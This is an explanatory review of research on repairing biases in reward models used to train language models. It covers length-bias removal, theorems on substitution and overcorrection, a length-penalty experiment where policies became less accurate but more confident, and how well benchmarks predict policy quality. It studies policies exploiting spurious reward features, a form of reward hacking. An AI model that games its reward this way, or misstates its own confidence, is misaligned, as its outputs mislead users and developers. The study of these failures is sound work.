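score = g₁ × length + g₂ × confidence + … + remainder

The repair then removes one of them:

repaired score = score − g₁ × length

If you repeat the regression on the same outputs, length has a weight of exactly zero and the other weights are unchanged. A check for length bias on those outputs will therefore always pass, whatever the policy does later.

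Lamparth and colleagues judge the repair by comparing a policy trained on the original scores with one trained on the repaired scores. They check whether true reward (the quality developers want) changed, and whether any other spurious feature changed on average. A feature is spurious if it adds no information about true reward once the other features are known.

| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
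|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with side effects |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The outcome can also depend on which outputs the developer used to fit the repair. In a simulation with a curved bias, changing the average of the targeted feature in those outputs turned a gain of 0.14 in true reward into a loss of 0.10.

One weakness of this scheme is that it counts a change in either direction as a side effect. A length repair that also makes a policy less overconfident is classed as a "success with side effects", although most developers would welcome that change.

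### Four policies with the same benchmark result

According to the first theorem, a repair that passes a given set of tests can lead to success, success with side effects, substitution or overcorrection, depending on which policy developers train. This holds even if the benchmark includes the true reward of every test output.

A small example, adapted from the proof, shows why. The score is length + confidence + accuracy, each measured in standard deviations. The three are uncorrelated in the test outputs, and only accuracy matters to users. The repair removes length and leaves confidence + accuracy.

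In the starting policy's answers, length may be correlated with resolution and generator identity. If the features are normally distributed and β is 1, rewarding length raises the average of every other feature by its correlation with length. Taking length out of the score removes that increase.

| Starting policy | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
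|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
| C | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Policy C's longer answers are a little more accurate and less confident. The original score therefore raised its accuracy by 1.25 and its confidence by only 0.5. After the repair, both rise by 1. All four rows have the same test outputs, scores and repair, so no benchmark based on these can tell the rows apart.

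The published proof uses a positive correlation between length and the second spurious feature, which puts that feature in the case labelled substitution. The table uses a negative correlation to show a bias that actually grows. The proof holds for either sign.

The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. It also relies on test outputs that differ from the starting policy's own. If the test outputs come from that policy and β is known, a developer can estimate the effect of training by weighting each output in proportion to exp(score / β). This estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely gives.

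Accuracy tests also don't detect changes in the scale of the scores. In one of the paper's examples, removing a feature raises the scores' standard deviation by 26%, which has the same effect on training as lowering β by about a fifth.

According to the second theorem, a developer can identify the outcome by measuring true reward and every listed spurious feature in the outputs of both trained policies. This follows almost directly from the definitions, so the theorem is mainly useful as a list of what to measure. The guarantee covers only the features on the list. It also uses averages, so it would miss a policy that became overconfident on hard questions and equally underconfident on easy ones.

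### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues tested whether substitution happens in practice by training the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on scores from the reward model Skywork-V2-Llama-8B. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens of answer, and trained four policies with different random seeds at each setting.

They then tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on TriviaQA, where a model writes its own answer to a factual question. The policies also stated how likely each TriviaQA answer was to be right.

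| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong (0.5 = chance) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Policies trained with the larger penalty were wrong more often but claimed to be more certain. Training without a penalty did not noticeably change accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the damage. MMLU alone would not have revealed it. Sycophancy, measured by how often a policy changed its answer after a user questioned it, did not change significantly.

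The researchers classify this as harmful substitution, using TriviaQA accuracy as a proxy for true reward. But stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so the amount by which confidence exceeded accuracy grew from 24 points without the penalty to 43 with the larger one. The experiment doesn't show how the policies lost accuracy, or whether the reward model's preference for confidence was responsible. The researchers think it unlikely that the penalty made the policies refuse more questions, but they did not measure this.

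The 8-point penalty was also stronger than necessary, since it made answers shorter than they had been before any training. Training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, partly because the training setup cut them off at 256 tokens. Skywork-V2-Llama-8B is also one of the reward models that penalised verbose solutions in an earlier test. The 4-point penalty was enough to cancel the growth in length, and its effects on accuracy and confidence were too small to be clear with four seeds. The experiment is therefore better evidence about an excessive length penalty than about a well-chosen one.

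The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy under the larger penalty is 0.29 to 0.52, so the size of the loss is also uncertain. All of these results come from one policy model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. No one asked people which policy's answers they preferred, and a user may like a shorter answer to a chat prompt even if the policy that wrote it does worse at trivia.

Miao and colleagues (2025) provide some support. They tried a similar length penalty on three larger policies, according to Lamparth and colleagues. GPT-4's preference for the trained policies still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was excessive refusals. But Miao and colleagues showed the excessive refusals only through examples and did not compare refusal rates with those of a policy trained without the penalty.

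### Two published repairs under best-of-N

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two existing methods. The local regression of Huang and colleagues subtracts the estimated effect of length from each score, and the method from *One Bias After Another* removes a verbosity direction inside the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues generated 64 answers to each prompt with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, then selected the answer that each reward model scored highest before and after applying each method.

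The table shows the correlation between score and length among answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt. The length-adjusted win rates compare the answers picked after the repair with those picked before it.

| Reward model | Correlation, no repair | Correlation, local regression | Correlation, direction removed | Win rate, local regression | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
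| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Local regression reduced the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 when all prompts were pooled. But best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

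Pooling answers across prompts can exaggerate the effect of length, so the regression may subtract too much. Suppose scores rise by 0.3 points per 100 words across all prompts, but by only 0.1 among answers to the same prompt. After subtracting 0.3, scores fall by 0.2 points per extra 100 words among the answers compared in best-of-N selection.

On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, the error was in the opposite direction, with all five reward models favouring longer answers to the same question after local regression. The share of AllenAI-Llama-8B's picks that were correct fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. For the other four models, it changed by less than a percentage point.

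Removing the direction worked better on AlpacaEval, with small but statistically significant gains for four of the five reward models. It failed for AllenAI-Llama-8B, even though it brought that model's correlation with length close to zero. Lamparth, Fein and Kochenderfer worked on both papers, so they helped develop the method that did better. They also ran the local regression at its default strength without tuning it for each reward model.

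These re-tests show that a pooled correlation can hide a failure. We can't tell from them whether another bias replaced the original one, because nobody measured confidence, flattery or other features in the selected answers. Overcorrection could equally explain the losses.

### Thirty repairs without a certificate

Lamparth and colleagues then examined 30 published works on repairing biases and asked whether each one had measured enough to certify success.

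| Evidence | Works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose, but the work did not measure enough other features | 12 |
| Effect of the repair on a policy's quality not isolated or not measured | 13 |

Two of the five failures appear only in the re-tests above. None of the 30 works measured how confident the policy's answers had become.

A repair may have worked even without proof that it removed the bias and had no side effects. FiMi-RM, for example, raised length-adjusted win rates while shortening answers in all seven settings tested. Such proof is also hard to get, because nobody can measure true reward directly or list every possible side effect. Still, a length repair could plausibly affect confidence, so the failure to check for this is a notable omission.

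Lamparth and colleagues propose rules for anyone who claims to have removed a bias:

- Use the repaired reward model in best-of-N or a short run of reinforcement learning, and report how the quality of the outputs changes. The judge of quality should not share the reward model's criteria.
- Measure features that the repair did not target, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
- Report the standard deviation of the scores before and after the repair.
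- Test at least two starting policies from different model families.
- Measure correlations among answers to the same prompt if the reward model will choose among such answers.
- Fit the repair on more than one kind of data, such as human and AI judgments, and check whether the outcome changes.
- If quality does not improve, try weaker versions of the repair. If one of them helps, the original was too strong. If none does, the repair has probably removed a real part of quality.

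Even a basic version of these tests requires training four policies, two for each starting model, and repeated runs would multiply that number. Best-of-N takes less compute but is a coarser test. A developer who follows every rule can claim only that no substitution occurred among the features measured.

### Does benchmark accuracy predict the quality of a trained policy?

Several groups have trained policies on many reward models to see whether higher benchmark accuracy leads to better policies. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of added noise, then used the others in turn as the true reward. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 different reward models.

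*RewardBench 2* (2025) also compares its scores with the results of trained policies. The last two rows use its figures for eight strong reward models from the same model family as the policy.

| Benchmark | Use of the reward model | Correlation with policy quality |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Best-of-N | 0.75 |
| RewardBench | Reinforcement learning | 0.61 |
| HelpSteer3 | Reinforcement learning | 0.37 |
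| M-RewardBench | Reinforcement learning | Between −0.32 and 0.32 |
| RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N | 0.35 |
| RewardBench 2 | Reinforcement learning | −0.22 |

The two highest figures are rank correlations from the experiment with added noise. Noise makes some reward models plainly bad, and any reasonable benchmark can identify those. The HelpSteer3 accuracies in *R-Align*, by contrast, all lie between 73% and 76%, a range too narrow to show much correlation. Even in the noise experiment, reward models with similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality.

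The eight reward models in the RewardBench 2 comparison differ more, with benchmark scores from 55.5 to 68.5. But the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best policy came from the reward model with the lowest benchmark score. The correlation between benchmark scores and policy scores was −0.22, which is indistinguishable from zero with eight reward models. Better reward models may not have stood out because the training changed the policies too little or because the tests of the policies were too coarse.

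*RewardBench 2* also found that a high benchmark score can fail to carry over to reinforcement learning when the reward model and the policy come from different model families. This agrees with the first theorem, in which changing only the starting policy changes the outcome.

A small change in a reward model's accuracy can also accompany a large change in the usefulness of the policy's answers. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Shen, Chen and colleagues in which extra training changed a reward model's accuracy by at most one point. People found the resulting policy's answers useful 57.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for the original.

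Some benchmarks predict policy quality better than others. Liu, Yao and colleagues found that reward models with higher RM-Bench scores produced larger best-of-N gains in code and mathematics. In *R-Align*, a score that also checks the reward model's reasoning had a correlation of 0.947 with policy quality. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* reports that its benchmark explained over 60% of the variation between policies, and *Personalized RewardBench* reports that its benchmark correlates more strongly with policy quality than other benchmarks do. In all four cases, the researchers had designed the benchmark or measure they were testing.

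A benchmark probably works best when its prompts resemble those the policy will eventually face. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* found that differences between the two sets of prompts can weaken the correlation between benchmark scores and policy performance. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) compared several measures on human preference data and found that accuracy best predicted people's ratings of the trained policies. It also found that a reward model's weakest results across domains may predict those ratings better than its average, since a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain.
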